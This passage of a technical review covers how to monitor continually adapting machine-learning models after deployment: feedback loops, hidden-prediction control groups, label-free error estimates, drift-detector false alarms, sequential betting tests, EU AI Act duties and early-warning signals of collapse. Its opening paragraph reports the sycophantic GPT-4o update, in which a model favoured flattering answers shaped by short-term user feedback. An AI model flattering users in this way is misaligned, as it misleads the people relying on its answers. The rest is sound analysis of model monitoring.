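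The sycophantic GPT-4o update was a single bad update and did not demonstrate a self-reinforcing loop. That would have required people to reward the sycophantic answers and a later update to learn from those rewards, and OpenAI withdrew the model within days. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The same mistake could compound in a model that is retrained on live ratings every few days, but developers rarely publish what they monitor in such systems. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let testers' concerns block a release even when the metrics are good.

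### Labels the system has not touched

An operator can limit the system's influence by having people label cases before they see its output. Adam and colleagues suggest doing this for a random fraction of patients, with clinicians recording their opinion just before the prediction and again just after it. Comparing the two opinions shows how often clinicians defer to the model. If they initially disagree with it on 40 patients and adopt its answer for 24 of them, they defer in 60% of disagreements. A rise in this share means the records are becoming less independent of the model, although deferring is sensible when the model is right. Blind labels can correct a wrong diagnosis, but they can't show how a patient would have fared under different treatment.

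When the system's predictions change outcomes, the operator needs an unexposed group of randomly chosen cases for which the system makes a prediction but nobody sees it. Accuracy in this group is free of the system's direct influence. In the last row of the first example, the records of exposed patients give an accuracy of 95.3%. An unexposed group of 250 patients would give about 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.3 points, so the gap would be obvious.

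The group also makes it possible to compare survival between exposed and unexposed patients, which would assess the system's effect on health in a way that accuracy alone would not. Commenting on a study of how accurate predictions can lead to worse care, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre argued for judging medical AI by patients' overall health outcomes.

If the system is useful, hiding its predictions deprives some patients of a benefit, so operators will want to keep that group small. A hospital that sees 1,000 patients a month and hides the output for 2% of them needs more than a year to collect 250 such cases. The system may still influence how these patients are treated, because clinicians who also treat patients with visible predictions can carry habits from one group to the other.

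Random exploration serves the same purpose where the system decides which cases anyone examines. A bank could approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom its model would reject, and a police force could choose some patrol areas at random. Suppose a policing system always sends patrols to the same one of two areas, but the force picks the area at random on 5% of days. Over 1,000 days, the neglected area gets about 25 visits. If each visit has a 10% chance of discovering a crime, there is a 93% chance of at least one discovery, which would show that the other area does not have all the crime. But 25 visits are far too few to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 11%. In medicine, Adam and colleagues object that randomised decisions could reduce clinicians' trust in a model, because two similar patients might get different predictions.

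### What EU law requires

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, and to address any remaining feedback loops with appropriate mitigation measures (European Commission, *Article 15*).

The paragraph does not require a measurement, an alarm threshold or an unexposed group. Article 15 also requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy, but does not specify how independent the labels used to calculate that figure must be. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions and examines the difficulty of putting them into practice.

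These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. According to the National Law Review, the earlier date applies to high-risk systems in law enforcement and the later one to those in medical devices.

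## Estimating errors without labels

The hospital that hides its model's output for 2% of patients waits more than a year for 250 independent labels, but it has the inputs and predictions immediately. Several methods try to estimate the error rate from these without new labels, though most also use labelled examples from before deployment. Each method depends on an assumption about how the data an operator can observe relate to the model's errors.

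### A second model that predicts mistakes

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test needs a true label for every prediction it counts. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues replace the true errors with estimates in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024). They train a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's error from the input alone. This can be easier than the original task if the mistakes are concentrated in a recognisable group. In one experiment, the deployed model did badly on photographs of blond men, so the error estimator mainly had to recognise blond men.

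The estimators were still poor, explaining only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors on four tabular datasets. Amoukou and colleagues therefore use the estimates only to separate large errors from small ones. They use labelled data from before deployment to choose two cut-offs, one above which an error counts as large and one above which an estimate leads them to flag the input. They pick the pair that catches the most large errors while keeping wrong flags below a fifth of all flags.

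Suppose 10% of the original inputs have large errors, and the estimator flags 12% of inputs, including 3% that it wrongly flags because their errors are small. After deployment, it flags 25% of inputs. If wrong flags still make up at most 3% of inputs, at least 22% have large errors. The alarm goes off when this lower bound, minus a margin from a confidence sequence, exceeds the original 10% plus a tolerance.

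The false-alarm guarantee requires that the share of wrongly flagged inputs does not rise after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues checked this condition using true labels and found that it held only about half the time, although the rise was often less than one percentage point.

On artificial shifts in the four datasets, the cut-off method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Substituting the estimated errors directly into the original test detected 67%, and 41% of alarms were false. The detection rates are not quite comparable, because each method was scored on the shifts that its own labelled version had flagged. Those were 2,971 of 7,273 shifts for the cut-off method and 1,218 for direct substitution. On US census data from different states and years, the cut-off method detected 48% of harmful shifts and 2% of its alarms were false, while direct substitution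 detected 1%.

All of these experiments used a fixed model. In an adapting system, the estimator would soon be predicting the mistakes of an earlier version of the model.

### Uncertainty as a stand-in for error

Schirmer and colleagues avoid this by using the current model's own uncertainty, defined as one minus its highest label probability. A prediction made with 70% confidence has an uncertainty of 0.3. The probabilities need not be accurate, but wrong predictions should tend to have higher uncertainty than right ones. Since Tent pushes uncertainty down on every input, a fixed cut-off would flag fewer and fewer of them. The monitor therefore recalculates the cut-off after each update:

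1. Before deployment, it runs the original model on 1,000 labelled examples and picks the uncertainty cut-off $\lambda_0$ that best separates wrong predictions from right ones. (The criterion is the F1 score, which penalises both missed mistakes and wrong flags.) It also calculates an upper bound on the original error.
2. After update *k*, it runs the new model on the same 1,000 examples and picks a new cut-off $\lambda_k$.
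3. It measures the share of new, unlabelled inputs with uncertainty above $\lambda_k$.
4. It averages these shares over all steps since deployment and subtracts the share of original examples that the first cut-off flagged wrongly. Subtracting a statistical margin gives a lower bound on the average error.
5. It raises an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound from the first step plus the tolerance.

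Without the statistical margin, the bound after *t* steps is

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k \;\ge\; \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} P_k(u_k>\lambda_k) \;-\; \mathrm{FP}_0,$$

where $R_k$ is the true error at step *k* and $u_k$ is the uncertainty. $\mathrm{FP}_k$ is the share of inputs that the monitor flags although the prediction is right, and $\mathrm{FN}_k$ is the share that it leaves unflagged although the prediction is wrong. The subscript 0 refers to the original data. The bound rests on the assumption that

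$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} \mathrm{FP}_k \;\le\; \mathrm{FP}_0 + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} \mathrm{FN}_k.$$

This assumption allows wrong flags to become more common after deployment, but on average by no more than the share of mistakes that the monitor misses. It is weaker than the assumption of Amoukou and colleagues, which makes no such allowance. However, the bound is true exactly when the assumption is. The true error always equals the share flagged, minus the wrong flags, plus the missed mistakes, and substituting this into the bound gives the assumption back. The assumption therefore doesn't give the operator an easier condition to check.

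Some invented figures show what can go wrong when the assumption doesn't hold. The last column is the flagged share minus the 8% wrongly flagged on the original data.

| Case | Flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed mistakes | True error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 22% | 8% | 6% | 20% | 14% |
| Harder inputs, assumption holds | 45% | 10% | 6% | 41% | 37% |
| Unfamiliar inputs, assumption fails | 45% | 20% | 3% | 28% | 37% |
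| Confident mistakes, assumption holds | 10% | 2% | 40% | 48% | 2% |

In the third row, the model has low confidence on many inputs that it gets right, and the bound is nine points above the true error. In the fourth, the model is wrong about half the time but has high confidence. The assumption holds easily there because so many mistakes are missed, but the bound is only 2% and the alarm does not go off. The assumption therefore protects only against false alarms. Self-reinforcing drift under entropy minimisation moves a model toward the condition in the fourth row.

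### What the monitor detected

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with four adaptation methods, including Tent and SAR, and a tolerance of five percentage points. It raised no alarm on ordinary ImageNet photographs, or on satellite images from later years than the training data, where the error rose steadily but stayed within the tolerance. Under the most severe Gaussian noise, where the error was too high from the start, it raised an alarm with every method in fewer than 25 steps (under 800 images, at 32 per step).

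When the noise increased gradually, the label-free bound stayed close to the one calculated with true labels, so the lack of labels added little delay. Averaging the model's uncertainty did worse, giving a false alarm on ordinary ImageNet with one of the adaptation methods and missing the rise in error on a set of school portraits with all of them. Amoukou and colleagues' bound missed the severe noise with three of the five models tested, though Schirmer and colleagues computed it from uncertainties instead of a trained error estimator.

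Uncertainty was a poor stand-in for error with two adaptation methods that change only the final layer. Rescaling that layer at each update made the uncertainties too similar to separate correct predictions from wrong ones, and the alarm failed under severe noise. The distance from an image's features to the nearest class centre worked better. An operator without labels might not notice that a stand-in had stopped working. Schirmer and colleagues checked their assumption with true labels from the test stream and leave a label-free check to future work. The assumption failed throughout one run, in which the unadapted model was tested under severe noise. This is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor a frozen reference model in the same way.

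The monitor also detected the collapse induced in Tent with a very high learning rate of 0.1. With the tolerance raised to 20 points, the alarm came shortly after the error exceeded that level.

Uncertainty reveals this failure even though the failure tends to make a model confident, probably because of the labelled examples. A collapsed model also mislabels nearly all of the 1,000 original examples, so the best cut-off is one that flags almost everything, including new inputs. If that is the reason, the operator could have detected the collapse by checking accuracy on those 1,000 examples, which the method calculates anyway. The monitor would also be weakest when a model fails on new inputs but still handles the originals. For example, a model that fails only on foggy pictures would keep a normal cut-off, and its confident mistakes would not be flagged.

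The collapse was also forced by a learning rate chosen to break the model, and it happened within a few steps, before the monitor had built up a long record of good performance. The experiments include no slow collapse like ETA's, whose accuracy declined gradually after about 200 updates.

### Why late failures take longer to detect

The monitor tracks the average error since deployment. If the error is $e_0$ for *n* steps and then jumps to $e_1$, the average exceeds $e_0$ by the tolerance ε after another

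$$m = \frac{n\,\varepsilon}{e_1-e_0-\varepsilon}$$

steps. With an error of 20%, a jump to 100% and a tolerance of five points, *m* is *n*/15. The delay of 67 steps after 1,000 good ones therefore grows to about 667 after 10,000, and at 32 images per step the model will have mislabelled more than 21,000 images in the meantime. If the error jumps only to 30%, *m* equals *n*, so 10,000 good steps delay the crossing by another 10,000.

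The average also dilutes a gradual collapse. Suppose that after 10,000 steps at 20% error, the error climbs evenly to 100% over the next 5,000. The current error passes 25% after about 310 of those steps, but the average takes about 2,830, by which time the current error is already 65%. These figures assume that every label is known. Without labels, the statistical margin and the mistakes that the label-free bound misses add to the delay.

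An operator can average over a window of only the most recent steps. With a window of 1,000 steps, a jump in the error rate from 20% to 100% pushes the average past 25% after 63 steps, however long the system has been running. Shorter windows react faster but are noisier. If a model has a steady 20% error rate, a window of 100 predictions contains more than 25 mistakes about 9% of the time. With 1,000 predictions, chance alone would rarely push the average past 25%, which is about four standard deviations above 20%. The guarantee against false alarms covers only the average since deployment, so extending it to every window would require a new proof.

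**Restarts.** The operator can instead begin a new test every 1,000 steps, so that no more than 1,000 good steps can dilute a failure. Each new test still compares the error with its level before deployment, so a slow decline can't shift the baseline, as it can with the running average in ASR. But each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues allow a probability of 20% for one test. If five independent tests each had a 20% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 67%. Dividing the 20% among 100 tests would keep the total at 20%, but it would roughly double the statistical margin in each test and so delay real alarms. For systems where late detection is very harmful, Schirmer and colleagues suggest limiting how often false alarms occur instead of the probability of ever having one.

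### Disagreement under dropout

*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) estimates the accuracy of each batch separately, so a long run of accurate batches does not hide a later failure. The method needs no labelled examples. It makes ten slightly damaged copies of the current model using dropout, which switches off random parts of a network's internal signals. The estimated error is the share of cases in which a copy gives a different label from the intact model.

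The rate at which copies of a model disagree can be measured without labels, and it equals their error rate if the copies behave like independently trained models and their votes are calibrated. Calibrated means that when 80% of the copies say "cat", the picture shows a cat 80% of the time. Suppose 80% of the copies say "cat" for a picture and 20% say "dog". A randomly chosen copy is then wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and two randomly chosen copies disagree with the same probability.

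A collapsing model breaks the calibration, because the copies agree on wrong answers. Lee and colleagues correct for this with pooled entropy. If *D* is the disagreement, *C* the number of labels and $H_{\text{pooled}}$ the pooled entropy of the copies' predictions on the batch, the estimate becomes

$$\text{estimated error} = D\left(\frac{H_{\text{pooled}}}{\ln C}\right)^{-3}.$$

The correction has no effect when predictions are spread evenly over the labels. If pooled entropy falls to 80% of its maximum, the correction turns a disagreement of 20% into an estimated error of 39%.

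The correction has the same weaknesses as pooled entropy. In a clinic where 85% of the tissue images are normal, a perfect classifier has a pooled entropy of 61% of the maximum, so the correction multiplies the estimated error by 4.4. A disagreement of 2% would then give an estimated error of 9%. If a collapsed model is so rigid that no copy ever disagrees with it, *D* is zero, and multiplying it by any finite factor still gives an estimated error of zero.

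Lee and colleagues tested the method on six adaptation methods, using a small network (ResNet-18) that adapted to 15 corruptions in a row. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between each estimate and the true accuracy of a batch.

| Benchmark | AETTA | Average confidence | Accuracy on labelled originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 labels (CIFAR10-C) | 6.0 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| 100 labels (CIFAR100-C) | 5.7 | 40.7 | 22.3 |
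| 1,000 labels (ImageNet-C) | 9.2 | 19.7 | 26.2 |

While Tent was failing on the 100-label benchmark, AETTA's estimate was also off by only 5.9 points, compared with 58.3 for average confidence. This is good evidence that the correction helps in the situation it was designed for. The estimates were less reliable with a larger network. When a ResNet-50 adapted to one corruption at a time, they were off by 28 points for one adaptation method and 37 for another. Even the typical error of six points is larger than a tolerance of five, so AETTA is better suited to detecting a collapse than to judging whether a small decline is acceptable.

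### AETTA against the entropy threshold

Lee and colleagues also used the estimates to trigger resets. Their rule restores the original model if the last five estimates are lower than the five before, or if the estimated accuracy falls below a fixed level such as 20%. They compared it with SAR's entropy threshold. CoTTA, RoTTA and SoTTA in the table are adaptation methods with their own protections against failure.

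| Adaptation method | Change in accuracy with AETTA resets (points) | With SAR's entropy threshold (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | +36.8 | +24.1 |
| EATA | +48.6 | 0.0 |
| CoTTA | +1.6 | 0.0 |
| SAR | −5.7 | 0.0 |
| RoTTA | −6.0 | −2.0 |
| SoTTA | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | +11.7 | +3.7 |

The entropy threshold apparently never triggered while EATA was failing, and AETTA's rule recovered almost 49 points. However, resetting EATA after every batch gained more, 51.3 points. The EATA result therefore shows that this model badly needed resets, but it is weak evidence that AETTA timed them well. The Tent result is better evidence of good timing, since AETTA's rule gained about three points more than resetting after every batch did.

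The losses in the lower half of the table come from using a short window. Suppose the rule triggers a reset when each of the last five estimates is lower than each of the five before. If the estimates varied independently around a steady level, this would happen by chance once in 252 checks. With 10,000 images per corruption and 64 per batch, there would be about nine needless resets over 15 corruptions. Lee and colleagues also smooth the estimates over time, which makes runs of falling values more likely. Methods that were adapting well therefore probably lost what they had learned.

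Schirmer and colleagues point out that AETTA offers no guarantee on false alarms, but they did not include it in their experiments. It is therefore unclear whether AETTA or their own method would detect a collapse first.

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (2026) proposes a related method that disturbs the image instead of the network. It erases more and more of each image and measures how sharply the entropy of the prediction rises. A prediction that depends on a few fragile cues should change abruptly, and the paper reports higher sensitivity as a model drifts toward collapse. But a fully collapsed model would give the same confident answer however much of the image was missing. Sensitivity would then fall again, as the gradient norm does, and an operator who checked only after the collapse would see a low reading that looked healthy.

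### The same inputs with different errors

A better signal would not remove the need for an assumption. For example, a clinic might use a classifier that calls patients ill if they cough. At first, half the patients are ill. 90% of the ill patients and 20% of the healthy ones cough, so 55% of all patients cough and the classifier's error is 15%. Later, the share who cough rises to 83%. Here are three possible reasons.

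| What changed | Patients who cough | Patients who are ill | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 55% | 50% | 15% |
| An outbreak brings in more ill patients | 83% | 90% | 11% |
| Other clinics send over more coughing patients | 83% | 70% | 17% |
| Smoke makes more healthy people cough | 83% | 50% | 43% |

In the last three rows, the inputs and the classifier's predictions and confidence are identical. Any calculation based only on these gives the same result whether the error is 11% or 43%. An alarm that uses such a calculation and goes off in the smoke must also go off in the outbreak, when the classifier is performing better than before.

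The bound of Schirmer and colleagues can also be wrong. If the classifier's confidence matches its original accuracy, it is 82% for patients who cough and 89% for the rest, so the monitor flags everyone who coughs. On the original data, 45% of patients are flagged wrongly, because they cough and are ill. After the change, 83% are flagged, so the lower bound on the error rate is 83 − 45 = 38%. That is correct in the smoke case and much too high in the other two, and only labels would show which case applies.

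Letting the classifier adapt does not help. Test-time adaptation uses only the inputs, so the same stream of patients produces the same updates whatever the true diagnoses are. The adapted models would be identical at every step, with the same entropy, predicted labels and disagreement under dropout.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without restrictions on the classifier, labelled original data and unlabelled new inputs determine its accuracy on those inputs only if they also determine how likely each label is for each one. Determining those probabilities requires an assumption about what changed. One common assumption is that each input keeps its old label probabilities, as with the patients from other clinics. Another is that each class keeps its old mix of inputs, as in the outbreak. Either assumption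 lets the operator calculate the error, but a method that is right under the first will be wrong under the second.

Label-free estimates can still be useful, and Garg and colleagues propose one themselves. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of original labelled examples below it equals the model's error on those examples. The share of new inputs below the same threshold is then the estimated error. On a wide range of real and artificial shifts, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. By the theorem, the method will still fail on some shifts, and unlabelled data cannot show whether the current shift is one of them. Error is easier to estimate in pure collapse, where the model has changed but the inputs and their correct labels have not. In that case, the model's accuracy on the original labelled examples is a fair estimate of its accuracy in service.

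Collecting more unlabelled data does not remove the need for labels. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove this for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of one. The set must include the true label at least, say, 90% of the time for every class. Even with unlimited unlabelled inputs, a method may be unable to distinguish two situations that call for sets of different sizes. To meet the target in both, it has to return needlessly large sets in one of them. A labelled audit solves this, but it needs enough examples of each class. For 1,000 classes, a 90% target and 95% confidence, their procedure needs at least 101 labels per class, or about 100,000 in total, before it can exclude any class from a set.

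## Alarm thresholds, delay and false alarms under harmless change

An operator who can't label everything has to decide when to look closer using signals that are easier to collect than labels. Each signal needs a threshold, which it can cross even in a healthy system by chance, because the operator checks often, or because the inputs have changed in a way the model can handle. Larger samples reduce chance variation, and sequential tests account for repeated checks. Neither prevents false alarms from harmless changes, which larger samples make easier to detect.

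### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an operator tests fresh, independent data once a day, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

$$1-0.95^{30} = 0.79.$$

With 14 independent signals instead of one, the chance of a false alarm on any single day is already 51%.

Harmful drift is rare, which makes matters worse. Suppose collapse begins in one window of updates in 1,000, and a detector raises an alarm in 95% of those windows and in 5% of the others. Over 1,000 windows, it raises about 0.95 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so the share of its alarms that are right is

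$$\frac{0.001\times 0.95}{0.001\times 0.95 + 0.999\times 0.05} = 0.019,$$

or about 2%. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%. Waiting for alarms in two successive windows raises the share to about 27% if the false alarms are independent. It doesn't help with a new camera, which may set off the detector in every window.

Checks that reuse earlier data are less independent than checks on separate samples, so false alarms accumulate more slowly. Ten equally spaced looks at a growing sample raise a 5% false-alarm rate to about 19%, compared with 40% for ten separate samples. The rate still approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, an ordinary lower confidence bound kept to its 10% error rate at any single look, but when they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had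 ever been wrong soon exceeded 10%.

One remedy is to divide the permitted 10% false-alarm rate among the checks, giving check number *i* a share of $6/(\pi^2 i^2)$. The shares never add up to more than one, however long monitoring lasts, but the 30th check gets a false-alarm rate of only 0.007%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that this made the bound much more conservative than their confidence sequence.

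### Five detectors on unchanged data

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) counted false alarms over 30 simulated days. Each day's batch came from the same table of about 30,000 people as the reference data, so every alarm was false. In a separate test, Singh gradually shifted the ages by up to 20 years.

Of the five detectors, the population stability index and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compare old and new data one column at a time. Maximum mean discrepancy and least-squares density difference compare all columns together. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new data from old.

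| Detector | False-alarm days, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Days detected, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 74% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 46% |

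The formula for the population stability index explains much of its poor result. If $q_i$ is the share of the reference data in bin *i* and $p_i$ the share of the new batch, the index is

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i-q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

No term in the index can be negative, so chance differences always add to the total. With *k* bins, a large reference set and *n* new examples, the index averages roughly (*k* − 1)/*n* when nothing has changed. With ten bins, that is 0.18 for a batch of 50 and 0.045 for a batch of 200. Singh used the customary alarm threshold of 0.2, which is only slightly above the average for a batch of 50. If any of the table's 14 columns can trigger the alarm, daily alarms are to be expected.

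Maximum mean discrepancy had almost no false alarms, but it also never detected the shift, so the absence of an alarm is little evidence that the data haven't shifted. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result when they tested Schirmer and colleagues' label-free monitor on images with increasing noise. It raised no alarm throughout the run, while both monitors that used true labels did.

Singh also tried the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Singh reports that this substantially reduced false alarms, but the counts in the tables are identical with and without it. Even without it, these tests raised alarms on fewer than the 1.5 days in 30 expected at a 5% false-alarm rate, so the software may already have applied some correction in both versions.

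The false-alarm experiment contains no shift, so it measures only false alarms caused by chance and repeated checking. The experiment with shifted ages can't measure how often harmless shifts cause alarms either, because it had no deployed model whose error could show whether the shift was harmful.

### Tests that bet against "nothing has changed"

The gambler in Timans and colleagues' test bets that error is too high, but a gambler can also bet against the claim that nothing has changed. If that claim is true, the gambler's expected wealth never rises above its starting value of 1. By Ville's inequality, an operator who raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20 then has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

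If something has changed, successful bets multiply the gambler's wealth, and the gambler stakes the larger amount on the next bet. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses this betting method to monitor whether a model's stated probabilities are still accurate. If the wealth grows by 5% per observation on average, it reaches 20 (the threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit) after about 62 observations and 100 (the threshold for a 1% limit) after about 95. The stricter limit therefore lengthens the delay by only about half.

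Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, bet on the entropy of a classifier's predictions. They first record the entropies on ordinary, unlabelled images. Each new entropy gets a rank *u* between 0 and 1, depending on how many of the recorded values lie below it, and the wealth is multiplied by

$$1+\epsilon\,(u-0.5).$$

The size and direction of the bet, ε, depend only on past results. If entropies have not changed, the rank *u* averages 0.5 and the bet is fair. With ε at 1, a rank of 0.9 multiplies wealth by 1.4, and a rank of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7.

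On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the wealth stayed below 1. With the mildest change in brightness and no adaptation, it reached $10^{200}$, which is very strong evidence that something changed but doesn't measure the size of the change. If the wealth took all 37,500 or so test images to reach that figure, it grew by about 1.2% per image. That growth could occur if the average rank moved from 0.50 to about 0.55, and at that rate the wealth would pass 20 after about 240 images. Even the strongest brightness change lowered the same network's accuracy only from 80% to 69%, so the mildest presumably did much less harm.

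Bar and colleagues acknowledge that a change in label frequencies could also set off their test and cause unnecessary adaptation. When they let the model adapt, its updates moved the entropies back toward their original distribution and the wealth levelled off. They interpret this as successful adaptation, but matching entropies do not guarantee accuracy. Under elastic distortion, a ResNet-50 reached 9.1% accuracy with their method and 18.6% without adaptation. They plot the wealth only for the brightness change, so it's unclear whether their alarm would have revealed this failure.

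Even with true labels, a test that detects only whether something has changed cannot distinguish harmful change from harmless change. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried a betting test that ranks each prediction's score, calculated with the true label, against earlier scores from the same stream. They used a classifier suited to data in which one class makes up 25% of cases. In one simulation, that share rose slowly from 10% to 45%, which did little harm. In another, it rose from 50% to 85%, which raised the error well beyond the tolerance. The test behaved similarly in both. It also missed a harmful shift that was present from the start, because it had no earlier, healthy scores for comparison.

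### An alarm that never stopped

Betting tests also depend on exchangeability, meaning that any order of the observations is equally likely. The errors of a model that learns from each result may not meet this condition, since every update affects later errors.

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a betting monitor on recorded streams of weather, traffic and electricity data. Frozen models made forecasts, and a small adapter learned to correct them as the true values arrived. The monitor compared the adapter's newest error with the previous 250. On exchangeable artificial scores, it raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. On the real streams, it raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms in each of the 135 runs, although a valid 5% limit would allow alarms in only about seven of them.

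The 135 runs came from only five datasets, and real weather and traffic do change, so some of these alarms may have been correct. To check, Han and Qu ran the whole updating system on artificial data with a regular pattern, random noise and no drift. The monitor raised 33 to 42 alarms in each of the 60 runs, so the system itself must have broken the test's assumption. The updates may not be the only cause. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so successive sets of true values shared 95 of their 96 entries, which also makes successive errors similar.

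The false alarms did damage because each one made the adapter more responsive and partly reset its estimate of uncertainty. During one episode in the weather data, this raised the peak error to twelve times its level without the monitor. With the other two forecasting models, the error grew so large at the same point that Han and Qu stopped all six runs. Of the two changes, only the partial reset was enough to cause this by itself. The harmless false resets in Lim and colleagues' experiments are therefore a poor guide to other systems.

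### Limiting false alarms over a lifetime or per year

The 5% limit in these tests applies to the system's whole lifetime. The alternative is to limit how often false alarms occur, usually by setting a minimum for the average run length, the average time to the first one. An average of 10,000 updates, for example, still allows a false alarm within the first 10,000 updates about 63% of the time if alarms come at random. For monitors that restart after each alarm, *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) gives a condition that covers every false alarm:

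$$\mathbb{E}[N_\tau] \le \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\tau],$$

where $N_\tau$ is the number of false alarms by the time τ at which the operator stops. With λ at one in 10,000, the operator should expect at most five false alarms in 50,000 updates.

If the operator limits how often false alarms occur, the evidence from a long healthy period can be discarded. The gambler from the labelled audits bets that the error rate is above 10%. Each error multiplies the gambler's wealth by 2.8, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.8. While the true error rate is 5%, the wealth shrinks by about 15% per label. If the error rate then jumps to 30%, a gambler who has kept the old evidence first has to win back everything lost during the healthy period.

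Starting a new gambler at every label avoids this, because one of them always starts close to the jump. But many gamblers have more chances to get lucky, so an alarm at 20 no longer keeps the lifetime false-alarm probability at 5%. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) warns that restarted tests need extra weighting or a divided error budget. If the operator divides the 5% as in the Bonferroni example above, later gamblers need more wealth to raise an alarm. If the operator limits the frequency of false alarms instead, all gamblers can use a threshold of 10,000, which guarantees an average of at least 10,000 labels before a false alarm.

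The table shows the approximate delay in labels after the jump, assuming average growth.

| Rule | Jump after 1,000 good labels | Jump after 10,000 good labels |
|---|---|---|
| One gambler, 5% lifetime limit | 1,070 | 10,500 |
| New gambler at every label, 5% lifetime limit | 113 | 144 |
| New gambler at every label, 10,000 labels per false alarm on average | 60 | 60 |

Most of the improvement comes from restarting, and the delay under a lifetime limit is then only about twice that under a frequency limit. (The single gambler would do better with a rule that stops betting during good periods, as the rule of Timans and colleagues does.) A frequency limit suits an alarm that prompts a person to look at a chart, while a lifetime limit makes more sense if the alarm takes a hospital system out of service.

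Neither limit is reliable if the data violate the test's assumptions. Han and Qu replayed their streams through detectors with a frequency limit, and these also raised alarms in all 135 runs. With a threshold of 10,000, the median was 320 alarms per run, whereas the theoretical limit on the average was between 1.3 and 5.2.

### Do fluctuations grow before a collapse?

Ecologists have looked for warnings that depend less on the details of a system. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, describe evidence that such signals may exist in systems as different as ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. The best-known idea is critical slowing down, which means that a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. If a share φ of each deviation remains at the next step and random noise adds a variance of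 σ², then

$$x_{t+1} = \varphi x_t + \text{noise}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(x)=\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\varphi^2}.$$

Autocorrelation, the correlation between successive values, equals φ. As φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then 0.99, the variance rises from 1.3σ² to 5.3σ² and then 50σ². An operator could look for the same rise in a model's pooled entropy or in the share of its outputs assigned to each label.

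Early warning signals have had some success in a real ecosystem. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports an experiment in which researchers gradually added predators to a lake over three years and used a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had fully changed. The comparison lake makes this better evidence than a historical record of a collapse, but the experiment covered only one pair of lakes.

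Historical records are misleading because researchers usually select them after a collapse. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated 1,000 populations under constant conditions, so none was approaching a tipping point, but 266 collapsed by chance. Before collapsing, these populations were more likely than the others to show rising variance and autocorrelation. To collapse by chance, a population has to move a long way in one direction, and that movement raises both measures.

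Someone who studied only the 266 collapses could mistake this for a successful warning. But when the signal appeared, the populations were still being pulled back toward their normal size, and most populations that strayed that far would have recovered. A follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), adds that any unusually large fluctuation can produce the same pattern, whether or not a collapse follows. The same selection error is easy to make with learning systems. Near the critical size in Ding's simulations, identical settings led to collapse in some runs and not in others, so a signal found by studying only the collapsed runs would need testing on the runs that survived.

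Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, argue that many feedback loops give no such warning at all. Their model has *N* possible outputs. In each round, it raises the probability of every output to a power α, rescales the results to add up to one, and mixes in a share β of fresh, evenly spread data:

$$P_{t+1}(s) = (1-\beta)\frac{P_t(s)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{r}P_t(r)^{\alpha}}+\frac{\beta}{N}.$$

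When α is above 1, common outputs become more common. An even spread of outputs is stable only while α is below 1/(1 − β). With 50 outputs and 0.3% fresh data, entropy falls abruptly from 3.91 to 1.18 nats at that threshold. Truong and Truong conclude that variance and autocorrelation give no advance notice because the change is a jump.

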